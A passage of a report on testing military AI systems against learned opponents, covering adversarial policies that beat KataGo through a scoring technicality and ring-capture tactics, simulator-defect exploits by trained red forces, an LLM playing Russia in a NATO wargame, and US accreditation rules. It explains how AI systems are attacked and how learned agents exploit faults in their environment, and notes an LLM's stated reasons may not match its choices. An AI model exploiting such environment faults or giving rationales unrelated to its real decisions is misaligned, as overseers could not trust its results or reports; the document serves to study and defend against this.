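Another way to test feasibility is to ask people to use the tactic. They study recordings of red's wins, practise, and then try to beat blue without help from the learned policy. If they succeed, the tactic doesn't depend on a machine's reaction speed or a pattern that only a neural network could produce.

The result is useful only if the crew works under the enemy's limits. If its screen shows the simulator's true state, the test can't show whether the strategy would work with the enemy's sensors. Testers should also record every attempt, including the failures, and how much practice the crew had. It also helps to have the same crew try an ordinary attack as a control. If it wins just as often that way, it may simply be better than blue.

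The best-documented trial of this kind comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row. KataGo, a Go program, combines a neural network that proposes moves with a search through possible continuations. Its users measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

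In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in any position, but couldn't read the network's weights. In the games themselves, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### The first Go attack and the scoring dispute

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, when KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker secures a small corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so, and the game ends when the attacker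 passes too.

The result then depends on how the weak stones are counted. Human players would normally agree that they are dead and remove them, which would give KataGo a huge win. The team used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, which left these stones on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate after its last move was a win by about 135 points on average, but one more pass ended the game with KataGo losing by about 86.

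Go players objected to this in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. Several argued that KataGo had won by the rules people use and had lost only because of an artifact of automatic scoring. Some also believed the team had made KataGo play under different rules from those it had trained on.

The second claim was wrong. KataGo trains under many rule sets, including close variants of this one, and its network receives the current rules as an input. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. One player who had raised the objection withdrew it after checking the rules. A member of the team conceded in the discussion that the attacker wins "via a technicality", but pointed out that KataGo's training had covered it.

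A better objection, which held up, is that KataGo's users almost always run it with search, and a little search is enough for it to calculate what happens if both sides pass. One commenter reported that KataGo's creator could not get it to make the mistake with even a tiny amount of search. The team's own results are less clear-cut but point the same way. A compute-intensive version of the attack won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits, 8% with 16, and none with 32 or more.

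The first attack thus exploited a real error by KataGo's network, but the error mattered only under a particular scoring convention and with almost no search. A comparable win in the valley might rely on rules that end the battle once nobody has fired for a minute and count the road as blocked if any red vehicle is near it. If blue stopped firing because the remaining red vehicle was out of ammunition, the simulator would score a win for red. The testers would have learned something about how blue decides that a fight is over, but not that an enemy could stop a convoy this way.

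### The attack that a person learned

The team next prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The team then trained a new attacker with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and this one won by capturing stones.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often reflects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting well above human strength. When KataGo had 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. These wins don't depend on a scoring convention,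 because the captured ring is removed from the board.

A Go expert on the team studied the recorded games and learned to win with the attack. Playing without help from a program, the expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a KataGo version the team had not built. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

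The player was an expert, so these wins need a control for skill, which the handicap games provide. The expert gave the bot three, five and finally nine extra stones at the start and won each time. A human professional given nine extra stones would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine, so the expert's win at that handicap must be due to the ring tactic rather than playing strength.

The human expert may have adapted the strategy to Leela Zero better than the attacking program did, since someone who understands why a tactic works can adjust it to a new opponent. The program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, and it kept predicting KataGo's moves even in those games. The expert also beat Leela Zero, although the paper doesn't say how many attempts that took.

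The trial is also a limited model for military tests because both Go players see the whole board, neither has to aim, and they have no equipment that can fail. The games show that a person could understand and execute the strategy, but a tester in the valley would still have to check sensors, timing and equipment.

Executing a tactic is also easier than discovering it. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as the team knows, none had exploited the weakness before a program found it. An enemy without a copy of blue's software might likewise be able to use the farm ambush but never think of it. Blue would then be protected only until one crew succeeded and told the others.

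### Defences, and attacks that people could not copy

Retraining KataGo on such rings did not remove the weakness, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports two further attempts. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds, but the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The second used a program built around a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly, but it lost 78% of games at the same setting.

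A later design mixes transformer layers with the usual ones. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that this design cut the ring attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games that Wang's team supplied, not against an attacker trained to beat the new design. Earlier defences also held up well against old attacks but failed against new ones.

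The same expert tried to copy the later attacks by hand, again without a program's help during the game.

| Attack | Program's win rate | Expert's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attack on the transformer program | 78% at 65,536 visits | Won at 65,536 visits; the easiest to copy |
| Large-ring attack | 56% at 65,536 visits, against a newer KataGo | Won on the third attempt at 4,096 visits |
| Disguised ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | Needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits |
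| "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit; every attempt at 256 and 512 visits failed |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The attacker has to get KataGo's search to rate the gift highly without drawing so much of the search to that part of the board that KataGo reads one move further. The expert thinks the attacking program can balance KataGo's search across the board much more precisely than a person can.

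If people can carry out a strategy under the limits a real adversary would face, that is good evidence that the adversary could use it. But the adversary may have its own AI, so people's failure is much weaker evidence that it couldn't. For example, a program won nine games in ten with the gift attack at 512 visits, but a tester who required that humans be able to carry out the attack would have dismissed it.

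Failure may also mean that the trial was too short. If the expert's chance of success with the disguised ring was 1 in 20 per attempt, a trial of ten attempts would have produced no successes 60% of the time.

When only a machine can carry out a tactic, testers have to ask what computer the enemy could field. They can run red's policy on a computer that would fit in the enemy's vehicle and feed it only the enemy's sensor tracks. The Go researchers ran a version of this test by limiting the attackers' own search. At their normal setting of 600 visits a move, three of the weaker attackers won most of their games against opponents with 512 visits. Without any search, they still won between 13% and 29% of games. A less powerful computer would therefore have weakened these attacks without stopping them.

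The enemy would also need a way to train its policy. All these attackers were trained against the program they were meant to beat, or a closely related one. If nobody outside the blue force has blue's software, a tactic that only machine training would find is less likely to appear in the first months of a war than one a crew could work out for itself.

### What doctrine can show

Once testers know that an enemy could use a strategy, they can ask whether it would. They usually look at the enemy's doctrine, the principles and procedures that its forces train by. Doctrine suggests which tactics crews have practised, who may give an order, and how units expect to work together. If red's strategy requires a lieutenant to act without permission, and the enemy's lieutenants never do, the enemy will at least be slow to adopt it.

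*Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) describes how human players use evidence about a real enemy. Sullivan took part in twelve US military wargames in five years and led the enemy side in nine, with support from intelligence experts. The red commander had to know the enemy's doctrine and how it had fought and trained, as well as its units and weapons, and turn all this into a campaign.

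But an enemy's doctrine is weak evidence that it wouldn't use a tactic that works. The enemy wrote the doctrine before meeting this blue system, so it may not mention driverless convoys. Doctrine is also a poor guide to what commanders do under pressure. Sullivan recalls that the American plan for defending the Philippines in 1941 was to withdraw to the Bataan Peninsula and hold out there. On the eve of the Japanese attack, General Douglas MacArthur changed the plan and tried to defeat the landings on the beaches. A Japanese officer who had obtained the original plan would have predicted the wrong battle. In a 1982 exercise that simulated a Soviet nuclear attack, the plan required President Ronald Reagan to board the airborne command post, but he refused and stayed in the White House.

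Success also changes what crews do. In an invented war, 99% of red crews attack convoys along the road, as doctrine says, and win 10% of the time. The other 1% try the farm ambush and win 40% of the time. Each month, crews copy the tactics they hear about in proportion to how often those tactics won. Because the ambush wins four times as often, the ratio of ambushers to road attackers quadruples every month:

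1:99 → 4:99 → 16:99 → 64:99 → 256:99.

After four months, 72% of crews use the ambush. An order from headquarters could make it spread faster. It would spread more slowly if most ambushers died before they could report, or if blue changed its route. Predicting the crews' behavior from doctrine would have worked well for the first month but badly for the fifth.

### Moves that "would never happen"

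People on the blue side have an interest in declaring red's moves impossible. Sullivan writes that wargaming is full of stories of blue rejecting a red action because it "would never happen", or complaining that red cheated.

Sullivan's example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a wargame meant to validate a new way for the US armed services to fight together. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led the red side and exposed flaws in the concept. According to Sullivan, the leaders of Joint Forces Command responded that this could never happen, restarted the game and heavily constrained red. Sullivan calls the result a public relations disaster.

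Sullivan often plays red and tells the story from that side. The account doesn't list the moves that the command considered impossible or explain why it did, so readers can't tell whether Van Riper won by using a strategy available to a real adversary, by exploiting a fault in the game, or both. A restart doesn't prove bad faith, because if red destroys most of blue's force on the first day of a long and expensive exercise, the organisers may restore it so that everyone else can practise.

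A wargame that bars red from using its best move can still train staff officers, but it can't validate the concept that the move defeated. The result from before the ban should stay in the record until somebody shows what was wrong with it.

Testers can avoid a similar dispute by asking anyone who calls a move impossible to name the step that fails and the limit it breaks. If the objection is "Red could never have fired that fast," testers can settle this claim about decision time by checking the log and the specification. "They would never do that" is less specific, and may refer to equipment, doctrine, or merely what blue had prepared for. Red's players should be able to answer in writing, and someone who depends on neither side should decide.

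### Expert ratings and Turing-style tests

Expert reviews usually take one of two forms. In a realism rating, pilots or officers watch a replay and score the behaviour, perhaps from 1 to 5. In a Turing-style test, they watch replays of both human and computer-controlled players and say which are which. If they do no better than guessing, the computer's behaviour looks human to them.

A small Turing-style test can easily mislead. Suppose an instructor labels 12 of 20 replays correctly. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well 25% of the time, so the result isn't significant. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of replay look alike either, because the instructor's true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

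To show that experts really are close to guessing, testers need an equivalence test, which sets a margin in advance. If the margin is 10 percentage points on either side of 50%, the number of judgements needed is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 214.

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success if the experts are guessing. Judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, so the number needed is higher. Few organisations can spare enough fighter instructors.

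Even a perfect result would not show whether an enemy could use the strategy, because that is separate from whether the strategy looks human. All four combinations of these two properties occur.

| | A real enemy could do it | A real enemy could not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks human | An ambush timed with the crew's own cameras | The same ambush, timed with leaked positions |
| Looks strange | Reversing towards the driverless vehicle so that it stops | Driving through the ridge |

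An expert watching replays can't tell the two ambushes apart, because the leak is in red's input, not its movements. Such a review could also fail a tactic that is strange but workable. In one gift-attack game of Go on the team's website, the attacker's opening moves were so poor that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was 98% by move 24. A panel scoring that opening for realism would have given it a low mark.

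Human likeness matters more when the simulator is for training pilots. In a test of blue's weaknesses, a human-likeness score is no reason to accept or discard a tactic. Experts help more when they point to specific errors than when they give a score such as 2 out of 5, because testers can check a claim like "That missile can't lock on at this angle."

### Language models as opponents

Some organisations now use language models to play the enemy. Unlike most of the opponents discussed in this report, these models learned mainly from text rather than from millions of battles against blue, so they are less likely to find an obscure fault in a simulator. They can also give reasons for their actions, which a policy trained only on rewards can't.

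*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and a standard version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe identifies as 4.0, played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

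The institute's prompt told the model how much weight to give each Russian institution, with the most going to the Putin regime. It also set a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had to produce a single national decision on each of five turns. A gamemaster checked its answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged how believable the model's behaviour was.

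The attachés found many of the model's moves convincing. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. The attachés recognised this mixture of pressure and ambiguity from real Russian conduct. The moves also divided them, because some wanted to press on and others feared losing the public argument.

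The reviewers' main criticism was that the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and it raised the pressure in small, predictable steps whatever NATO did. It also commanded a state where nothing went wrong, with no supply problems or false reports from subordinates. It got some facts wrong too. It based a "safety zone" on a 1974 shipping convention that doesn't provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché noticed, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

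The prompt partly explains both the praise and the criticism. Wolfe says the escalation penalty rewarded caution and probably encouraged pressure below the threshold of war. The pattern that the attachés recognised as Russian came partly from the institute's own instructions. For the same reason, the model's restraint is not evidence that Russia would be restrained.

The design limits what we can conclude from the reviewers' judgements. The institute ran one game with one model, which was already dated, and Wolfe describes no comparison with a human red team. The reviewers knew they were judging an AI. Their opinions appear as summaries, not scores, so we can't tell how many found the behaviour credible overall. Wolfe acknowledges that validating the accuracy of such an opponent is inherently difficult.

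The model's rationales were also less informative than one might expect. The prompt required two or three sentences, and these mostly described what a move achieved, not why the model chose it over the alternatives. Wolfe proposes that future prompts require the model to list the options it considered and its reasons for rejecting them. This would help reviewers find mistakes such as the gas sales to Poland. However, the model may produce a well-written reason that had little to do with its choice.

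### What a motive adds

A good account of an enemy's motives can show under which conditions it would choose a strategy. Suppose that the farm ambush stops the convoy 40% of the time and always costs red both vehicles, while an attack along the road succeeds 10% of the time and costs half a vehicle on average. If stopping the convoy is worth V to the enemy and a vehicle is worth L, the ambush is the better choice when

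0.4V − 2L > 0.1V − 0.5L,

which simplifies to V > 5L. An enemy would refuse the ambush if the trucks carried spare tyres, but might accept it if they carried the last fuel for a surrounded brigade. The specification's limit of one lost vehicle hides this, because it rules out the ambush at any price.

Intelligence analysts can work with a threshold like this one even if they don't know exactly how a commander values a vehicle. They may know that the enemy has 2,000 of them in storage, or that its government has punished officers for losing any. Such facts help testers estimate how often blue would face the ambush and which convoys would attract it.

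A strong motive doesn't make a physically impossible move possible. A determined crew still can't drive through a ridge or see a truck that its sensors can't detect. People can also think of a motive for almost any move, so a plausible motive is weak evidence that the move is realistic. The language model's offer to Poland made political sense as an attempt to divide the alliance, but Russia had no such gas trade with Poland to adjust.

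An apparent lack of motive is a poor reason to dismiss a strategy that has passed the physical checks. The enemy's priorities can change quickly, and blue's analysts may have failed to imagine why the enemy would accept the losses. If the analysts can't think of a reason for the enemy to use the ambush, testers can rank it below a strategy that fits the enemy's known aims, but they should keep it on the list and note what would have to change for the enemy to want it.

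## Deciding what the result counts for

Once testers know how red won and whether a real enemy could do the same, they have to decide what the win means for blue. Each tactic they understand leads to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Action | Example from the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator defect | Repair the simulator, retrain red and rerun the test | Red drives through the ridge |
| Unavailable now, but possible later | Record it as a future threat | Red fires 2 s after the first truck appears, while today's crews need 15 s |
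| Available, but contrary to known doctrine | Keep it in the results, with a label | The farm ambush costs red both vehicles, and analysts expect the enemy to accept the loss of only one |
| Available and plausible | Count it against blue | Red fires from the bend and gets away with at least one vehicle |

After a repair, testers should rerun every battle, including those that blue won, because the same defect may have helped blue elsewhere.

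The record of a future threat should include what would make the tactic possible, such as software that aims and fires without the crew, and roughly when the enemy might have it. If that date falls within blue's service life, testers can train a second opponent with the future equipment and report its results separately. A doctrine label should come with its supporting evidence and a date, so that someone can remove the label when the enemy changes its habits.

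Classifying tactics is better than classifying single battles, but some tactics have parts that need to be classified separately. For example, if red used leaked positions to exploit a blind spot in blue's sensors, the leak is a simulator defect. The blind spot stays under investigation until a red force without the leak has tried to exploit it.

### Unresolved wins

Sometimes nobody can find out why red won. Suppose blue stops in the middle of the road in ten battles, and neither the logs nor the replays explain it. If the form offers only four outcomes, someone has to pick one, and the record won't show that the cause is unknown. The choice may also depend on who fills in the form. Blue's developers have a reason to call the stop a simulator defect, and a red team that wants credit for a discovery has a reason to call it a weakness.

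Testers therefore need a fifth category for unresolved wins. Each entry should list the person responsible, the evidence that would settle the question and a date for the next review. Without these details, testers will use the category for inconvenient results that nobody intends to examine.

When some of red's wins remain unexplained, testers report blue's loss rate as a range. In a hypothetical test of 200 battles, red wins 44: 24 with plausible tactics, 10 with the farm ambush and 10 for unknown reasons. Blue's loss rate to plausible tactics is between 12% and 17%, depending on how many of the unexplained wins turn out to be plausible. Testers report the ambush losses, another 5%, separately with their label. Reporting only the 12% would count every unexplained defeat as a success for blue.

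As with the ridge, to find blue's loss rate against an enemy that never uses the ambush, testers would have to train another red force that can't use it. Leaving out those ten wins would not give that rate.

### When an investigation is worth its cost

Suppose it costs 1 unit to investigate a win and 20 units to ignore a real weakness. If p is the probability that the weakness is real, ignoring it costs 20p on average. Investigation is cheaper when

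1 < 20p, or p > 5%.

This calculation assumes that investigators always recognize a real weakness and never mistake an artifact for one. It also assumes that engineers then remove the weakness without further work or expense, and that nobody would otherwise have found a weakness that was ignored. The calculation also requires the effort of investigating and the harm from an ignored weakness to be in the same units, which is awkward when one is engineers' time and the other may be soldiers' lives.

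Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Let C be the cost of investigating, L the loss from a weakness that stays in blue, and R the cost of a repair. Let d be the chance that investigators recognise a real weakness, and f the chance that they mistake an artifact for one and pay for a useless repair. Investigation is then worthwhile when

C + (1 − p) × f × R < p × d × (L − R).

With the invented values C = 1, L = 20, R = 4, d = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the threshold rises from 5% to about 12%.

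Many doubtful wins are worth investigating even at the higher threshold. In the earlier example with two independent simulators, 18% of the wins that failed to repeat were genuine, so each unrepeated win would still be worth investigating. But if only 10% of red's original wins had been genuine, that share would have been 2.4%, and testers could reasonably have set the unrepeated wins aside.

If a test team doesn't have time to investigate every win above the threshold, it can rank them by the expected saving per unit spent on investigation. Suppose one win has a 10% chance of being real and takes 1 unit to investigate, while another has a 50% chance and takes 10 units. Under the simpler assumptions, investigating the first saves 2 units on average. Investigating the second saves 10 on average, but that is only 1 per unit spent, so the team should start with the first.

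The threshold only helps testers decide whether to investigate. A 6% chance that a weakness is real can justify a week of work, but it is a poor reason to record a defeat for blue.

### Exploratory search and scored runs

Training a red force is a search for ways to beat blue. The share of battles red wins during training is a poor guide to how often blue would lose in service, because training favors tactics that have already worked.

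In a hypothetical search, testers try 500 variants of an ambush in 20 battles each, and every variant has a true win rate of 30%. By chance alone, the best-looking variant will probably win 12 or 13 of its 20 battles, or 60% to 65%. If the testers report that figure, they will overstate the true rate by about a factor of two. If they run the same variant in 200 new battles, they will get a result close to 30%.

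Testers should therefore report the search and the scored runs separately. They report which weaknesses they found in the search and how much searching it took. Before the scored runs, they fix the versions of the simulator, blue and red, the set of starting conditions, the number of battles and the scoring rule. They then count every battle. A real weakness that turns up in the search but never in the scored runs still belongs in the report, without a rate, because an enemy might look for it too.

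Testers also need to withhold some test material from blue's developers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. For a learned opponent, the equivalent would be a set of starting conditions and at least one red policy that blue's developers have never had access to. Otherwise blue may do well only because its developers have tuned it against that particular opponent.

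### What US rules require of a simulator

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024). They apply when a simulation supplies official results, known as results for record, in place of live data that an operational test needs. The manual explicitly covers models of threats.

The organisation that runs the operational test must accredit the simulation for its intended use, against criteria it sets at the start, including how much uncertainty is acceptable. For programmes that DOT&E oversees, accreditation must come before the runs for record unless DOT&E grants a waiver. The organisation can't accredit the simulation until validation is complete for the relevant part of the *operational envelope*, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. For example, it can't accredit a simulator for an ambush in an orchard at night if the simulator has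 been validated only for convoys on roads in daylight.

A report needs numerical estimates of both chance variation and errors that stay the same in every run. In the invented test, 24 plausible wins in 200 battles give a rate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 17%. That interval leaves out constant errors, such as a wrong estimate of the enemy radar's range, which can matter far more. The Department of Defense's guidebook on simulation for testing uses the unknown performance of a foreign weapon as its example of uncertainty from lack of information.

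Data used to create, fit or train a simulation can't also be used to validate it. If engineers correct the simulated ridge with a survey of the valley, they need to test the correction on a different hill to show that it works in general. Likewise, if developers trained red to stay close to recordings of real crews, its resemblance to those recordings is no evidence that it behaves realistically.

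The rules also limit extrapolation. Testers should collect live data from as much of the envelope as possible. Where they have none, they must discuss the results in the context of the simulation's limitations, and the lack of data may prevent accreditation for that part of the envelope.

When live data are missing, the manual allows several substitutes:

- Testers can vary the inputs to see which ones change the result.
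- They can compare the simulation with a more detailed one.
- Experts can review its behaviour.
- Testers can validate the parts of a model, and the connections between them, separately.
- They can extend live results to new conditions with a physical law, if they quantify the uncertainty.

For the farm ambush, a laboratory could test the missile's seeker, and driving a real vehicle past the farm could test the sensors. Neither test would reveal an error in how the simulator combines the two, so that needs its own check.

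The amount of work can vary with the stakes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires organisations to balance verification, validation and accreditation against the importance and risk of the decision. The US guidebook refers programme managers to related NATO guidelines for identifying, analysing and mitigating the risk of using a simulation.

### Gaps in the rules for learned opponents

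A learned red force that stands in for an enemy in runs for record seems to count as a threat model under Manual 5000.102, so someone has to accredit it. But no US rule or guidebook appears to explain how to accredit a learned opponent.

Manual 5000.101 tells testers to focus accreditation of a test environment on how faithfully it represents the US system and its surroundings. That passage doesn't mention the enemy's behaviour, and the manual excludes reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves fuller discussion of reinforcement learning, and of accrediting data and models, to future releases.

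The closest match is the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, which recommends "realistic adversary AI" and repeated tests with different kinds of attack. It also acknowledges that assumptions about an adversary's behaviour may not match real threats, which could make the tests less effective. Its section on adversarial testing doesn't explain how to decide whether an adversary AI is realistic enough.

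The rules seem to have changed little since 2024. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, shows no revision of the instruction behind both manuals since December 2024. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for modernising the Pentagon's weapons-testing policies, including bringing testers in earlier and making more use of digital twins. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) in August, the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of them.

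### A smaller test office

DOT&E, the office that checks these accreditations, has shrunk. It reviews validation plans for the programmes it oversees, decides on waivers and independently analyses the simulation results. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered a reorganisation that cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the letter, which cites GAO. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. A programme that leaves the list must still accredit its simulations, but without DOT&E's outside check.

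GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had more programmes to cover, some in fields where they lacked expertise. Judging a learned opponent takes knowledge of machine learning, simulation and foreign weapons, so it is probably one of the harder tasks for a small staff.

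Fast-track programmes get even less scrutiny. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that, as of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a streamlined route for fielding new equipment. DOT&E staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests.

In the letter, two Democratic lawmakers, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, call the reorganisation reckless and urge the Pentagon to reverse it. The Pentagon defends it as a way to save money, and estimated in its original memorandum that it would save more than $300 million a year. In June 2026 DOT&E was analysing whether its staff matched its workload.

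Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E had also removed all its public reports from its website. Those annual reports were one of the few places where outsiders could learn how far a programme's results depended on simulation.

### Accrediting an opponent that changes

Red may fight differently each time it retrains. An approval can cover the simulator, the procedure that trains red, or one frozen policy, but each option leaves something uncovered.

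An approval that covers only the simulator formally still applies after the red policy is retrained, but the new policy may go where nobody has compared the simulation with reality. For example, validators may have checked vehicles on the valley's roads and tracks, while the retrained red force attacks through an orchard. Testers can mark the validated area on a map beforehand and have software flag every battle that leaves it. A flagged win may still be genuine, but it relies on the simulator being accurate outside the area where validators checked it.

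Approving the training procedure would fix red's specification, reward, learning algorithm and amount of training, along with the checks that each finished policy must pass. The US Army's rules, as described in the guidebook on simulation, offer a partial precedent. An official can accredit a simulation for a class of applications, and a new application within that class need not repeat the whole validation. But a simulation used in an operational test needs a new accreditation for each new intended use, although testers can usually concentrate on what has changed.

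A training procedure is also harder to validate than an ordinary program because it can produce a different policy each time. Manual 5000.101 requires testers of AI-enabled systems to allow for this. If 20 policies from the same procedure all pass their checks, up to 14% of future policies could still fail them, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, testers would need 59 policies without a failure. The checks might still miss a fault that no one has thought of.

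A frozen policy is the easiest to accredit, because records must identify the exact version of the model and anyone with the files can replay the policy's battles. But it goes out of date as soon as blue changes. For example, a test that kept using the first Go attacker would have suggested that the change to KataGo's passing had made KataGo safe.

It makes sense to combine the three. Testers accredit the simulator for a stated part of the envelope and approve a training procedure. For each scored test, they freeze several policies that the procedure produced. After each retraining, they repeat the checks for leaks and breaches of the specification, and look for new tactics. They need a full review only if red does something new or leaves the validated area.

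They also have to check red and the simulator together. Manual 5000.102 requires this for combinations of accredited models, whose assumptions may conflict. For example, a policy trained to act once a second may behave differently in a simulator that calls it ten times a second.

Red should not keep learning during the scored runs. If it did, the final score would combine results from different versions of Red and would not describe any one of them.

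### What a report on a defeat should contain

The next table shows a report on the farm ambush, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Blue's sensors miss vehicles parked behind the farm; red lets the lead vehicle pass and destroys the trucks |
| Outcome | Available, but contrary to known doctrine; one reviewer considers it plausible |
| Intended use and accreditation | Estimating convoy losses by day; simulator accredited for roads and farm tracks |
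| Versions | Simulator 4.2, blue 3.1, red policy 17, opponent specification 6, list of random seeds |
| Training | 12 policies trained, all inspected, 2 relied on a simulator fault; red trained against blue's actual software |
| Exploratory search | 500 variants, 20 battles each; not part of the score |
| Scored runs | 10 wins with this tactic in 200 battles |
| Diagnosis | Red still wins with sensor tracks after retraining; the tactic repeats in one of two other simulators |
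| Live data | A real vehicle missed the parked target on 14 of 20 passes; nobody used these data to fit the simulator |
| Uncertainty | 3% to 9% of battles from chance alone; effect of a longer-range radar unknown |
| Limitations | No validation at night or in dust |
| Next step | Add a side-facing sensor, retrain red against the new version and repeat the test |

Manual 5000.102 requires every simulation report to include at least the uncertainty, the assumptions, capabilities and limitations, and the live data used for validation. The remaining rows let a reader check the decision. The diagnosis row should include results that contradict the diagnosis, such as the ambush's failure in one simulator. The outcome row should record disagreement, because new intelligence may later show that an outvoted reviewer was right.

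The next step has to include retraining, because a retrained red may simply move to the other side of the road.

Much of such a report has to stay secret because the manual requires protection for any report that reveals a weakness an adversary could exploit. But the counts in the training row don't reveal where blue is vulnerable, so test organisations could publish them and add data that the public record lacks.
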